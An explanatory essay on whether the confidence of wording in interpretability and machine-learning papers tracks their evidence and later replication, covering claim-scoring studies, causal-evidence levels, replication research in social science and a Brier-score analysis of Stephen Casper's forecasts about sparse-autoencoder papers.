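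Shao and Sourati also compared citations among papers from the same year. By the mid-2010s, papers with less certain conclusions tended to receive more citations in all ten fields, although the relationship weakened afterwards. Along with the pattern across journals, this makes it harder to argue that overstatement always benefits a paper. It doesn't show that hedging leads to more citations, because important papers may also address harder questions.

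The study measures how confident authors sound without checking whether that confidence is justified. Mathematicians may sound more confident than biologists because they can prove their results. Shao and Sourati recommend comparing the language with statistical measures of uncertainty, but they did not do this themselves. They also acknowledge that their scoring is imperfect and covers only abstracts. Their hand-labelled sentences all came from the life sciences, so testing the model on them doesn't establish how well it scores computer science papers.

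### Scoring claims against a paper's own evidence

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to the NeurIPS question about claims. They extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Eight AI models searched the rest of each paper for supporting text, tables and figures, then scored each claim from 0 (fits its evidence) to 1 (clear overstatement).

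The models scored each claim once from the paper alone and again with each peer review. The reviews changed the scores little. Scores rose by 0.028 on average, with 51.0% going up and 32.6% going down.

To check the scores, two evaluators with PhD-level training each rated 30 claims and their evidence. Agreement between the human and automated ratings was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha. That is reasonable for a subjective judgement, but 30 claims is a small sample from more than 10,000. The researchers also trained smaller models to predict the scores. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.649 with the average of the AI models' scores, not with human ratings.

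James and colleagues also worded one finding in four ways while keeping the evidence fixed. The finding came from an existing paper and concerned how a model's representations of text move during training. A version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. One that claimed to "formally prove" the result scored 0.85, because the evidence was experimental and included no proof. The other two scored 0.2 and 0.6. The trained model's scores therefore depended on wording, at least in examples that the researchers had written to differ.

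Across all the claims, those with higher scores contained more words such as "guaranteed" and "completely", but slightly fewer verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate", which are standard boosters. Counting boosters may therefore detect overstatement as poorly as counting hedges detects doubt.

The scores don't show how common overstatement is in machine learning. James and colleagues do not report an overall share of overstated claims, and they included only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score, which excludes the most disputed ones. A well-stated claim can also be false if the experiment behind it was flawed. Like the two earlier studies, this one does not examine interpretability separately, but smaller audits have.

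### Status notes and limitations sections compared

The limitations section of *RIGOURATE* is fairly typical of conference papers. James and colleagues warn that the system may need adapting for other conferences and fields, that it checks whether a paper's own evidence supports its claims, not whether they are true, and that a high score should lead to closer human review, not rejection. They report in the main text, but not in this section, that the human check covered only 30 claims.

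In his note on Othello-GPT, Nanda told readers that the core results had taken about 20 hours and that he trusted them more than the details. Conference papers have no obvious place for such information. The nearest equivalent may be a NeurIPS checklist question about computing power, which asks authors to disclose whether the project used more than the reported experiments did, for example on failed attempts. This gives readers some idea of how much work went unreported, but not of how much the authors trust the result.

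ACL requires authors to include a limitations section however solid their result is, so its presence doesn't show whether they have doubts. The section also comes at the end of the paper, where readers may not reach it and people summarizing the work may leave it out. Status notes are optional, so readers can learn something from an author's decision to write one.

A limitations section is easier to check than an epistemic status note. If a paper says that only one model was tested, a reviewer can confirm it, and other researchers know to try a second. But an author who is 90% sure that the result will hold in other models might write the same limitations section as one who is only 50% sure. A status note could include that estimate.

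## Does the wording of a claim track its evidence or its later replication?

Many interpretability claims are causal, for example that a component performs a task or that a feature controls a behavior. In 2026 two groups of researchers compared the wording of such claims with the evidence behind them, but neither reported whether carefully worded claims fared better in later research. That comparison is possible in the social sciences, where researchers have repeated hundreds of published experiments.

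### Three levels of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that authors should say which kind of causal question they have answered. They use Judea Pearl's three levels. Observational evidence shows that two things occur together. Interventional evidence shows the average effect of changing one of them. Counterfactual evidence concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if one activation had been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

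In a pilot study, they gave each claim two scores, one for the level of evidence its method can provide and one for the level its wording implies. The difference is the gap:

gap = max(0, claim level − method level).

A claim that says less than its evidence allows therefore scores zero, the same as a claim that matches its evidence exactly.

| Level | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
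| 1. Observational | Linear probes, recording which SAE features activate | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Interventional | Ablation, activation patching, steering (adding a direction to the activations) | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests that a component is necessary, proofs that a mechanism is unique | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

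Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on layer 6 of a language model, and the probe tells positive reviews from negative ones with 85% accuracy. A probe only observes activations, so this is level 1 evidence. It supports the claim "sentiment is decodable from layer 6". If the researcher writes "the model encodes sentiment in layer 6", the wording is at level 3, and the gap between wording and evidence is two levels.

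The stronger sentence could be false even though the probe works. The probe might have picked up something that correlates with sentiment, such as review length. Different probes can also reach the same accuracy using different directions, and the model may not use any of them. To get level 2 evidence, the researcher could change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's output changes. Even then, the direction might mix sentiment with other concepts, or another direction might work equally well.

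These rules are strict. Nanda's edits to Othello-GPT's board representation are level 2 evidence, but "the network represents the board" is level 3 wording, so even that claim would have a gap of one.

The rules also depend on what people mean by a few common verbs. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers say "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from". Their appendix is inconsistent about "encodes". The instructions for annotators put it at level 3, but a later checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only observational evidence. By the checklist, the sentence about layer 6 has no gap.

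### About half the claims went beyond their evidence

The pilot study covered 186 claims from 50 papers, published between 2021 and 2026 at conferences and workshops or as preprints. Joshi and colleagues chose the papers to cover the main methods in the field and did not sample them at random. They left one claim out of the gap calculations because it came from conceptual analysis.

Of the remaining 185 claims, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one level and 23 had a gap of two. So a reader could take the wording of 53.5% of them as stronger than the evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%.

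Most one-level gaps came from activation patching. Typically, researchers find that patching a set of components changes the model's behavior, and then call those components "the circuit". The experiment shows that changing these components is enough to shift the output, but it doesn't rule out that changing a different set could have the same effect.

However, "the circuit" may just mean "the circuit we found". Joshi and colleagues therefore made a more conservative count, accepting claims whose only problem was a definite article or a conventional verb. This removed 12 claims and lowered the share to 47.0%.

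The average share was highest in papers on circuit discovery, at 64%, and lowest in applied papers, at 35%. Applied papers mostly report whether a system works, for example whether a probe catches the requests it should, which less often requires verbs like "computes". But there were only seven applied papers, against 16 on circuits, and each paper counted equally however many claims it contained, so one or two unusual papers could have moved the applied figure considerably.

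Claims in abstracts had a gap about as often as claims elsewhere in the papers (53.3% against 52.9%). If authors used stronger verbs only to save space, the main text should have had fewer gaps. The similarity suggests that using stronger verbs is a habit of the field, although only 51 of the claims came from outside an abstract.

### How much the figures depend on the annotator

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation. People defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples that guided the model, and arranged a fact-check of 43 claims, 84% of which needed no correction. Most of the errors were about where in a paper a claim appeared, but in two cases the model had misclassified the method.

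Joshi and colleagues then had seven AI models classify all 186 claims again, using the same instructions. The models agreed fairly well on the method level, which describes what an experiment can show, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66. They agreed less on the claim level, which describes what a sentence asserts. Alpha there was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance, and all seven models chose the same level for only 34.4% of the claims.

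The share of claims labelled as having a gap ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% with Mistral Large, and averaged about 51% across the seven models. With Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 41.9% in the rerun, nearly 12 percentage points lower than in the main annotation. Joshi and colleagues say they expected a difference because the main annotation had involved human oversight and repeated refinement, while the rerun used one fixed prompt per claim.

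The confidence interval of 44% to 63% reflects how much the result might change with a different set of papers, but not with a different annotator. "Between a third and two-thirds" is a safer summary than 53.5%.

Agreement between AI models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent readers, because the models had probably all learned from interpretability papers and may share the same misreadings. People directly checked the levels for only about 25 claims. The model calls cost an estimated $139 in total, so other researchers could cheaply try different rules, but a panel of human readers would better test how people understand the claims.

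### Hedging and replication in the pilot study

The annotators had instructions to score a hedged claim as if the hedge were absent, so "layer 6 may encode sentiment" gets the same level as "layer 6 encodes sentiment". They could record the hedge only in their notes and by lowering their confidence in the score. Similarly, a paper whose abstract refers to "the circuit" gets the same score whether or not it later includes the caveat that other circuits may exist.

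Joshi and colleagues did this on purpose, because they wanted to measure what someone might take away from skimming an abstract, and such a reader could miss the qualification. Their figures therefore cannot show whether hedging brings a claim closer to its evidence. The annotator's notes mention an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap. There is no matching figure for the 86 claims without a gap, so hedges may or may not have been more common among the better-worded claims.

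To assess replication, the study's annotators also searched for later papers, reports of problems with the code, forum posts and authors' retrospectives, and marked each claim as replicated, partly replicated, failed or lacking evidence. The appendix does not report how many claims fell into each group or whether the groups differed in wording.

The data could support such a comparison, since the main data file has columns for both the gap and the replication status. The analysis script includes a Fisher's exact test, which checks for an association in a small table of counts, but Joshi and colleagues disabled that part of the script and do not explain why. They promise the annotations on request, after the papers' authors have had time to examine them, but elsewhere describe a de-identified version as publicly available.

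Even with the file, the test might not reveal much. Claims in the same paper often depend on the same experiments, so they tend to replicate or fail to replicate together. The number of independent outcomes is therefore closer to the number of papers that someone has tried to replicate, which is at most 50 and probably far fewer.

Two of the worked examples show why the test would be worth running. In one paper, researchers claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm that a network had learned. Their wording was one or two levels above their evidence, yet several groups later replicated the findings. In the other, an evaluation of sparse autoencoders, Chaudhary and Geiger matched their wording to their evidence, and their results also held up.

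A claim can go beyond what its experiment supports and still be right. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable.

### Unstated assumptions

A reader may also need to know the assumptions behind a causal claim. Suppose that patching ten components restores a behavior. Concluding that these components normally produce the behavior requires assuming, among other things, that patching did not activate another pathway that is usually idle. Economists call these identification assumptions, and they commonly state them when they make causal claims.

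Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. They argue that researchers often report a good score on some measure, such as how much of a behavior a circuit reproduces, as if it settled the causal question. A high score shows what changed during the experiment, but not that the proposed mechanism is the only explanation for the change.

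In their larger audit, Lin and Liu found that none of 30 papers had a section stating its identification assumptions. However, the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. Abstracts seldom mention what sections a paper contains, so the coders could easily have missed such a section.

A smaller audit of ten papers provides better evidence, because the coder also searched the main text. None had a dedicated section, six discussed their assumptions in part, and four did not state them at all. But a single person did the coding, and Lin and Liu had picked the papers deliberately rather than at random.

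The coders of the 30 papers often disagreed about what counts as disclosure. They gave the same answer for 57% of the papers, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26. One source of disagreement was whether an informal remark about limitations counts as a partial statement of assumptions. Lin and Liu see the disagreement as support for their proposal, because they think coders would have easily recognized a clear statement. It could also mean that the coding rules were vague, or that the abstracts contained too little information to apply them.

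The coders agreed somewhat better on whether authors had used a performance score in place of stated assumptions (kappa 0.43). Authors did so in 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. By the lower count, they did so in all six papers on sparse autoencoders but in only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on how patching can mislead made authors in that area more careful. With so few papers, this is only a plausible guess.

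Lin and Liu propose that authors do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

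Stating the assumption behind a claim is more useful to other researchers than hedging it. Readers who see that a set of components "may" be responsible for a behavior learn to be careful, but not what to check. If they know the claim assumes there is no backup pathway, they can look for one.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that the proposal could also produce boilerplate. They want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from ones that authors list only to satisfy the rule. ACL's mandatory limitations sections raise the same difficulty.

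### A proposal for continuous review

Even a carefully worded paper can't take account of experiments that nobody has done yet. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) proposed a system in which researchers would continue reviewing work after publication. Its main example concerns small networks trained on group operations, a family that includes clock arithmetic. Two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts of how the networks perform these operations. A third paper found that both accounts were partly right, but that differences in method had made the results impossible to compare directly.

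Lan and colleagues want to build a shared platform for results that do not fit into a paper, such as replications, failed experiments and criticism of a single graph. Researchers already post much of this material on LessWrong, X and Discord, where it may be hard to find and can disappear. Over time, the platform's users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines for checking new work.

Users could also link each claim to the experiments and assumptions that support it. If someone later found a flaw in a benchmark, the software could lower the scores of the claims that relied on it and alert anyone following those claims. The scores would be suggestions, and users could disagree about what a claim depends on. Raemon mentioned a similar idea in 2018, attaching probabilities to individual claims, but here the estimates would change as new evidence came in.

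A platform like this could eventually supply the records to compare how claims are worded with whether they replicate. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users yet. Researchers also usually gain more from publishing a new paper than from checking an old one. The proposed rewards are public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions, but no one has tried either in this setting.

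A recent forum post, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, shows what such reviews might look like. It divides the paper into four claims. The scientific claim is that models have a "cognitive space" where they keep some intermediate results. The methodological claim is that two tools can find this space and that the J-Lens is the better one. The pragmatic claim is that the J-Lens is useful in practice, for example in checking whether a model is aligned. The philosophical claim is that the space is analogous to a global workspace, a concept from theories of consciousness.

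The post reports replicating the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. That is good evidence that the central finding isn't peculiar to Anthropic's models. It bears much less on the analogy with a global workspace, which depends partly on how one defines the term. Recording the whole paper as "replicated" might lead readers to think the experiment had confirmed all four claims.

### Wording and replication in social science

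In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) compared the wording of 299 studies in psychology and behavioral economics with their replication results. Other researchers had repeated each study under a preregistered plan. The replications succeeded 42% of the time, with success in most cases defined as a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

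Herzenstein and colleagues first tried to predict these outcomes from facts about each study (such as its topic, sample size, effect size and p-value), its authors and the replication. They then added measures of the text, including numerical representations of the words, counts of words in various categories, readability scores and a measure of how closely the text followed the structure of a story.

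They judged the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a study that replicated than to one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions from the facts alone scored 0.696, those from the text describing the study scored 0.703, and those from both scored 0.725.

The text was therefore about as informative as the long list of facts, but much of their information overlapped. A model that combined the two put about three more pairs out of every hundred in the right order than a model that used only the facts. The researchers repeated the analysis with 10,000 random divisions of the data, and the combined model did better than the facts-only model in 70% of them.

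Abstracts were much less useful. Among the studies with long enough abstracts, adding all the measures of the abstract's text to the facts lowered the AUC from 0.675 to 0.666. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest this is because many journals have strict rules for writing abstracts.

Studies that replicated tended to have more words for quantities, more prepositions and more words from a "certainty" category. Studies that failed to replicate tended to have more abstract language and more positive words, such as "strong" and "important". There was weaker evidence that they also had more words from a category that includes "will", "may" and "might".

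Confident language was more common in the studies that replicated, and speculative language in those that failed to, which suggests that authors' wording may reflect what they know. But the "certainty" category includes words like "all" and "total", which may describe the data ("all participants") rather than the author's confidence. Boosters such as "showed" and "revealed" were also somewhat more common in the studies that failed.

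Some of the individual word categories may also have stood out by chance. Herzenstein and colleagues tested about 60 features of the text without preregistering their analysis. Seven word measures reached the usual level of statistical significance, but about three features would be expected to do so even if none mattered. The overall finding that text helps predict replication is therefore more secure than the finding about any one kind of word.

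They interpret the pattern as a sign that authors have an intuition about which of their results are solid, which affects how they write. To test this, they looked at six articles that each contained at least one study that replicated and at least one that didn't. Comparing studies within an article removes differences between authors. Of the 26 text features that differed at least moderately within these articles, 20 differed in the same direction as in the main analysis.

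The studies that replicated also had larger effects and lower p-values than the others in the same article, so their authors might have written more confidently simply because the results were stronger. Herzenstein and colleagues controlled for these statistics in their main analysis, but they couldn't in this one because six articles were too few.

A more direct test would be to ask authors how likely their result is to replicate, and then repeat the study. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind. The nearest evidence in the data comes from outside experts, who traded contracts on 99 of the studies before the replications. A contract paid $1 if the study replicated, so its final price can be read as a probability of replication.

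The prices correlated more strongly with the combined model's predictions (r = 0.61) than with those based on facts alone (r = 0.51). The experts may have picked up some of the same signals in the text that the model used. This is evidence about how experts respond to a paper, not about how well its authors judge their own work.

### What carries over to interpretability

Audits of interpretability papers should probably look beyond the abstract. In the social sciences, descriptions of individual studies contained most of the useful information, and abstracts added almost none. Yet the coders in Lin and Liu's larger audit read only abstracts, and nearly three-quarters of the claims in the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues came from abstracts.

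The social science results suggest looking at detail as well as confidence, because authors whose studies replicated tended to write more specifically. It is an open question whether interpretability results are more reliable when their status notes are specific, like Nanda's on Othello-GPT. The particular words that predicted replication outcomes in social science are unlikely to carry over to interpretability. For instance, words related to anxiety and physical sensation predicted failure to replicate, but that may have more to do with the topics psychologists study than with how they write.

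Replication works differently in psychology and interpretability. A psychologist who repeats an experiment recruits new participants, so chance alone can change the result. An interpretability researcher can often download the same model, run the same code and get almost the same numbers. The finding is more likely to fail when someone tries other prompts, another model or a different way of removing a component.

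Suppose a paper reports that patching certain components changes a model's answers, and calls those components "the mechanism". Later researchers might replicate the experiment but find a second set of components that does the same thing. The level 2 claim, that patching the original components changes the answers, would hold up, but the level 3 claim, that those components are the mechanism, would not. If strong wording in interpretability predicts anything, it may predict that later work will narrow a claim rather than overturn the result completely.

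Classifying replication outcomes would take some care. Devezer and Buzbas (2026) point out in *The Difference Between “Replicable” and “Not replicable” is not Itself Scientifically Replicable* that researchers usually calculate replication rates from yes-or-no verdicts, even though replications are rarely exact and differ from one another in ways that matter. The problem is probably greater in interpretability, where the purpose of a follow-up is often to change the model or the prompts.

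Researchers also choose which claims to retest, and they are more likely to pick a bold claim in a famous paper than a cautious one in an obscure workshop paper. Bold claims could then collect more failures simply because more people had tried to refute them. To avoid this, someone would have to select claims before knowing their outcomes and have them all tested.

The signal may also fade once people know about it. Herzenstein and colleagues recommend updating their model as new replications appear, partly because their own findings might change how authors write. The signal may also weaken if authors let AI draft their papers, because the wording would then reflect the AI's usual phrasing as well as the authors' judgement.

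A proper test would also need to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of claims worded in line with their evidence hold up, compared with 40% of those worded too strongly. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference, researchers would need about 95 independent claims of each kind. That is roughly as many claims as Joshi and colleagues annotated in total, but every one would need a known outcome. Claims from the same paper are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

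## How can stated confidence be scored, and how did explicit forecasts do?

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often claims at that confidence prove right. If an author is 80% sure of each of 100 claims and about 80 of them prove right, the author is well calibrated at that level. A handful of claims is too few to judge calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated author who makes ten separate claims at 80% will get six or fewer right about one time in eight.

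A well-calibrated author may still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose 60 out of 100 claims are true, and Ana gives all 100 a 60% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her numbers don't help readers decide which claims to rely on. Ben gives each true claim 90% and each false claim 80%. He is badly calibrated, because the claims he rates at 80% are never true, but his numbers separate the true claims from the false ones perfectly. A reader who knew Ben's record could ignore everything he rated at 80%.

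### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that reflects both abilities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

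Ana scores 0.24 and Ben scores 0.262. Ben's overconfidence about the 40 false claims raises his score slightly more than sorting them lowers it, so the score alone can hide a useful skill.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. If someone thinks an event has probability q but writes p, they should expect a score on that forecast of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

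The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating one's belief, and it is zero only when p = q. An author who is 70% sure but writes 95% adds 0.0625 to the expected score, the same amount as if they had written 45% to look modest.

### Why "preliminary" has no score

The formula needs a probability and an outcome, and the word "preliminary" provides neither. For example, the word appears in the lab-meeting disclaimer on Anthropic's October 2025 *Circuits Updates*. One item in that update was about features that respond to the same visual concept in different formats, including pictures made of text characters. Anthropic could defend having called this early work preliminary whether or not other researchers later found such features.

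An author could make the claim scorable by writing, for example, "I am 70% sure that by the end of 2027 another team will find features like these in an open model, using the test described below." This contains a probability, a test and a date. Readers need the test to agree on what counts as success, and they need the date because a forecast that hasn't come true could still do so later.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability methods must produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Authors who met that standard would already have supplied a test. For their stated confidence to be scored, they would need to add only a probability and a date.

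Another proposal, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), is that researchers treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, compare it with explicit alternatives, and calculate and report its uncertainty. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

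This would give readers a number that depends less on the author's self-assessment. But the number would still depend on the statistical model the author chose, so a 95% interval would not mean the claim had a 95% chance of passing a test on another network.

### Four outcomes for a claim

Most interpretability claims are not simply confirmed or refuted, so sorting their outcomes into four codes makes them easier to compare. The examples in the table all concern an invented claim that ablating five components stops a language model from completing repeated phrases.

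| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held up | Later tests that could have contradicted the claim supported it as worded | Other researchers use new prompts and a different kind of ablation, and get the same result |
| Narrowed | Part of the claim survived, or it is true in fewer cases than the wording implied | The model stops completing short phrases but still completes long ones |
| Overturned | Later evidence contradicted the main point, or the authors withdrew it | The effect came from a bug in the ablation code |
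| Untested | No one has reported a test that could have contradicted the claim | Nobody has followed it up |

Rerunning the same code on the same model checks for mistakes in the original calculation, but it isn't enough to count a claim as having held up. A lack of criticism isn't enough either, because nobody may have examined the claim.

The Brier score requires outcomes of 1 or 0, so someone has to decide whether a claim that later work narrowed counts as right or wrong. That choice can affect the score more than the author's stated confidence does. If the author gave the claim 80%, the squared error is 0.04 if it counts as right and 0.64 if it counts as wrong. The safest course is to report the score both ways. Untested claims have to be left out of the calculation.

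### Famous claims get retested

Leaving out untested claims creates a selection problem, because researchers retest famous claims more often than obscure ones. The methods that Méloux and colleagues list as having failed later checks were all influential, including probes, sparse autoencoders and feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Few people have reason to spend weeks checking a hedged forum post that hardly anyone has cited.

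Suppose researchers retest 50 of 100 confident claims and overturn 25, but retest only 10 of 100 hedged claims and overturn 4. The failure rates among tested claims are 50% and 40%, which makes the hedged claims look a little more reliable. But if researchers tested every claim, the failure rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75% for the confident claims and from 4% to 94% for the hedged ones.

This bias could go either way, so no simple correction fixes it. People who retest a famous claim may suspect it is wrong or want to build on it. Someone who follows up an obscure hedged post has probably found it unusually promising, so the hedged claims with known outcomes may be better than the rest.

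### Casper's forecasts of May 2024

Stephen Casper's forecasts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this problem. On 5 May 2024, he listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. The paper, which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, came out later that month and settled all ten forecasts at once, so nobody could choose which ones to check.

| What the paper might do | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
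|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down and see what changes | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Show a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Show that a model loses unwanted abilities when it runs through an SAE that never saw them in training | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
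| Find and fix a harmful behavior present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a new bug absent from that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Use an SAE to detect anomalies without special training | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Make arbitrary edits to a model, without picking easy cases | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

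The squared errors add up to 0.2226, which gives a Brier score of 0.022. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 30%, the exact share of events that happened, would have scored 0.21. Casper also gave every event that happened a higher probability than any event that didn't.

The choice of questions helped Casper's score somewhat. Weather forecasters often compare their results with a simple rule, such as predicting that tomorrow will be like today. The equivalent rule here predicts that Anthropic would repeat familiar kinds of experiment and do nothing more ambitious. Casper had pointed out that the first three items had already appeared in the interpretability literature. Giving those three 90% and the other seven 10% would have scored 0.010, better than Casper, although that forecast relies on his division of the list.

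Casper may also have been lucky. His Brier score was much better than the roughly 0.10 he should have expected if his probabilities were exactly right. That could mean he was too cautious, but if the events were independent, his probabilities implied a 25% chance of this exact set of outcomes, so luck alone could explain the score.

### Who decided what counted

Casper judged his own forecasts, which were also the subject of a play-money Manifold market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The market's creator agreed with him that the first three events had clearly happened and the others had not.

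One reader asked whether the paper's steering experiments, which changed the model's behavior by strengthening features, should count as a practical use. Casper, who posts as scasper, replied that the experiments satisfied his third item but not the sixth or tenth, because the researchers had not chosen the edits in advance or compared SAEs with other ways of making the same changes. He wished they had tried to make a predetermined set of edits from earlier work, though he acknowledged that a fair comparison would be hard because training an SAE takes so much computing power upfront.

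With only ten forecasts, a single decision like this can noticeably change the score. Casper's Brier score would have risen from 0.022 to 0.072 if the sixth item had counted as a success, or to 0.082 if the third had counted as a failure. Both are still well below 0.21, so his forecasts beat the simple baselines under any of these readings.

### Casper's own score of −0.74

Casper used a different measure. For each event with probability p, he gave the paper 1 − p points if the event happened and took away p points if it did not. The total is therefore the number of events that happened minus the number he expected:

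3 − (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

This score measures how the paper did against Casper's expectations, not how accurate his forecasts were. Someone who answered 30% to all ten questions would have expected three events and given the paper a score of zero, but their Brier score, where higher is worse, would have been more than nine times as high as his.

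Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed, and he separately accused Anthropic of overselling it. The figure of −0.74 only weakly supports the conclusion that the paper underperformed. The low probabilities he gave to seven events add up to one, so on average one of them would happen. If the events were independent, there was about a one in three chance that none would, which was the actual result.

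The events were related. A team trying to show that SAEs could compete with other tools might have done several of the seven, while a team with other priorities would probably have done none. This makes it less surprising for none of the seven to occur. The ten forecasts therefore count as far fewer than ten independent ones, and are closer to a single correct judgement about what kind of paper Anthropic would write.

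Casper also did not forecast whether the paper's claims were true. His reasons often concerned Anthropic's plans. For instance, he gave a 10% chance to adversarial training on SAE features because he thought the company was interested in the idea but not working on it at the time. A forecaster could have scored perfectly on all ten questions without knowing whether any feature in the paper would survive later tests.

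### The second set, and the trouble with "the next paper"

Later in 2024, Casper published eight new forecasts about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A method counted only if it competed with suitable alternatives in a fair comparison. He allowed other techniques that, like SAEs, break activations into a learned set of parts.

| What the next paper might do | Probability | Closest forecast in May |
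|---|---|---|
| Find and fix a harmful behavior present in the SAE's training data | 60% | 25% |
| Find new inputs that make the model misbehave | 20% | None |
| Detect anomalies | 20% | 15% |
| Find and fix a harmful behavior absent from the training data | 15% | 5% |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE | 15% | 20% |
| Make arbitrary edits | 15% | 5% |
| Attack a model, or train it to resist attack, through its SAE features | 10% | 10% |
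| Make a model resist harmful behaviors absent from the training data | 10% | 20% |

The largest change was in the first row, where Casper more than doubled his probability that SAEs would soon help fix a harmful behavior, even though Anthropic's paper had just disappointed him. He was now forecasting for three companies, which explains some of the increase if he thought one of the others was more likely to publish practical work.

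Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to how Casper planned to settle the forecasts. Shah wrote that if his team got good results on any one of the eight items, it would probably publish a paper on that alone. The team might also publish negative results, a general scientific study of SAEs, or an application that wasn't on the list. He therefore thought that the probabilities, which added up to 165%, should total well under 100%, at least if the next paper came from his team.

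Shah called "the next paper" a fragile test because it depended on how much work a team decided to put into one publication. He recommended asking whether each event would happen by a particular date.

In reply, scasper said that expecting 1.65 of the eight events did not seem too crazy and matched his beliefs, but he conceded that Shah had a good point. He promised to be "not complaining too much" if the next paper did only one of the things on the list but did it very well. Another commenter defended the total by taking "the next paper" to mean the next big one, which they thought would not be a paper of negative results. They still agreed that dates would be better.

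The Google DeepMind team, including Shah, did later publish negative results. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, describes their project on whether SAEs were useful in practice. They presented the text as a list of research snippets that they had not considered a good fit for a paper. Anyone scoring Casper's forecasts would have to decide whether to count it, since it addressed his subject directly but its authors did not call it a paper.

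In a comment on his follow-up post, *EIS XV: A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*, Casper said he was assuming that researchers who had identified the relevant SAE features could then use them to steer the model, and that identifying the problem was 80% of the challenge. The 60% forecast required researchers both to find a harmful behavior and to fix it, so a strict judge might not accept finding it alone.

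It is unclear from Casper's later comments how he scored the full set. If the 60% event happened and the other seven did not, his Brier score would be 0.041, and the paper would get −0.65 on his own measure. If none of the eight happened, the figures would be 0.066 and −1.65. His Brier score would still look good then, because he thought seven of the eight events were unlikely.

### Nanda's Metaculus question

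Neel Nanda had already asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether, within the next year, anyone would successfully use SAEs or a similar method on a practical task and beat the alternatives. Casper praised the question's rules. When the forecast stood at 63%, he called it surprisingly low and said he would bet on a higher figure.

Testing whether SAEs are useful also indirectly tests whether they find what researchers think they find. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues explain in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that researchers can't check features against the right answers, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. Improved performance on real tasks would be another kind of evidence, but an imperfect one, because a correct description of a network might have no practical use.

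It is also unclear how Metaculus resolved the question. A forecast of 63% would have a Brier score of 0.137 if the answer was yes and 0.397 if it was no. Casper did not say how much higher he would go, but a forecast of 80%, for example, would have scored 0.04 or 0.64.

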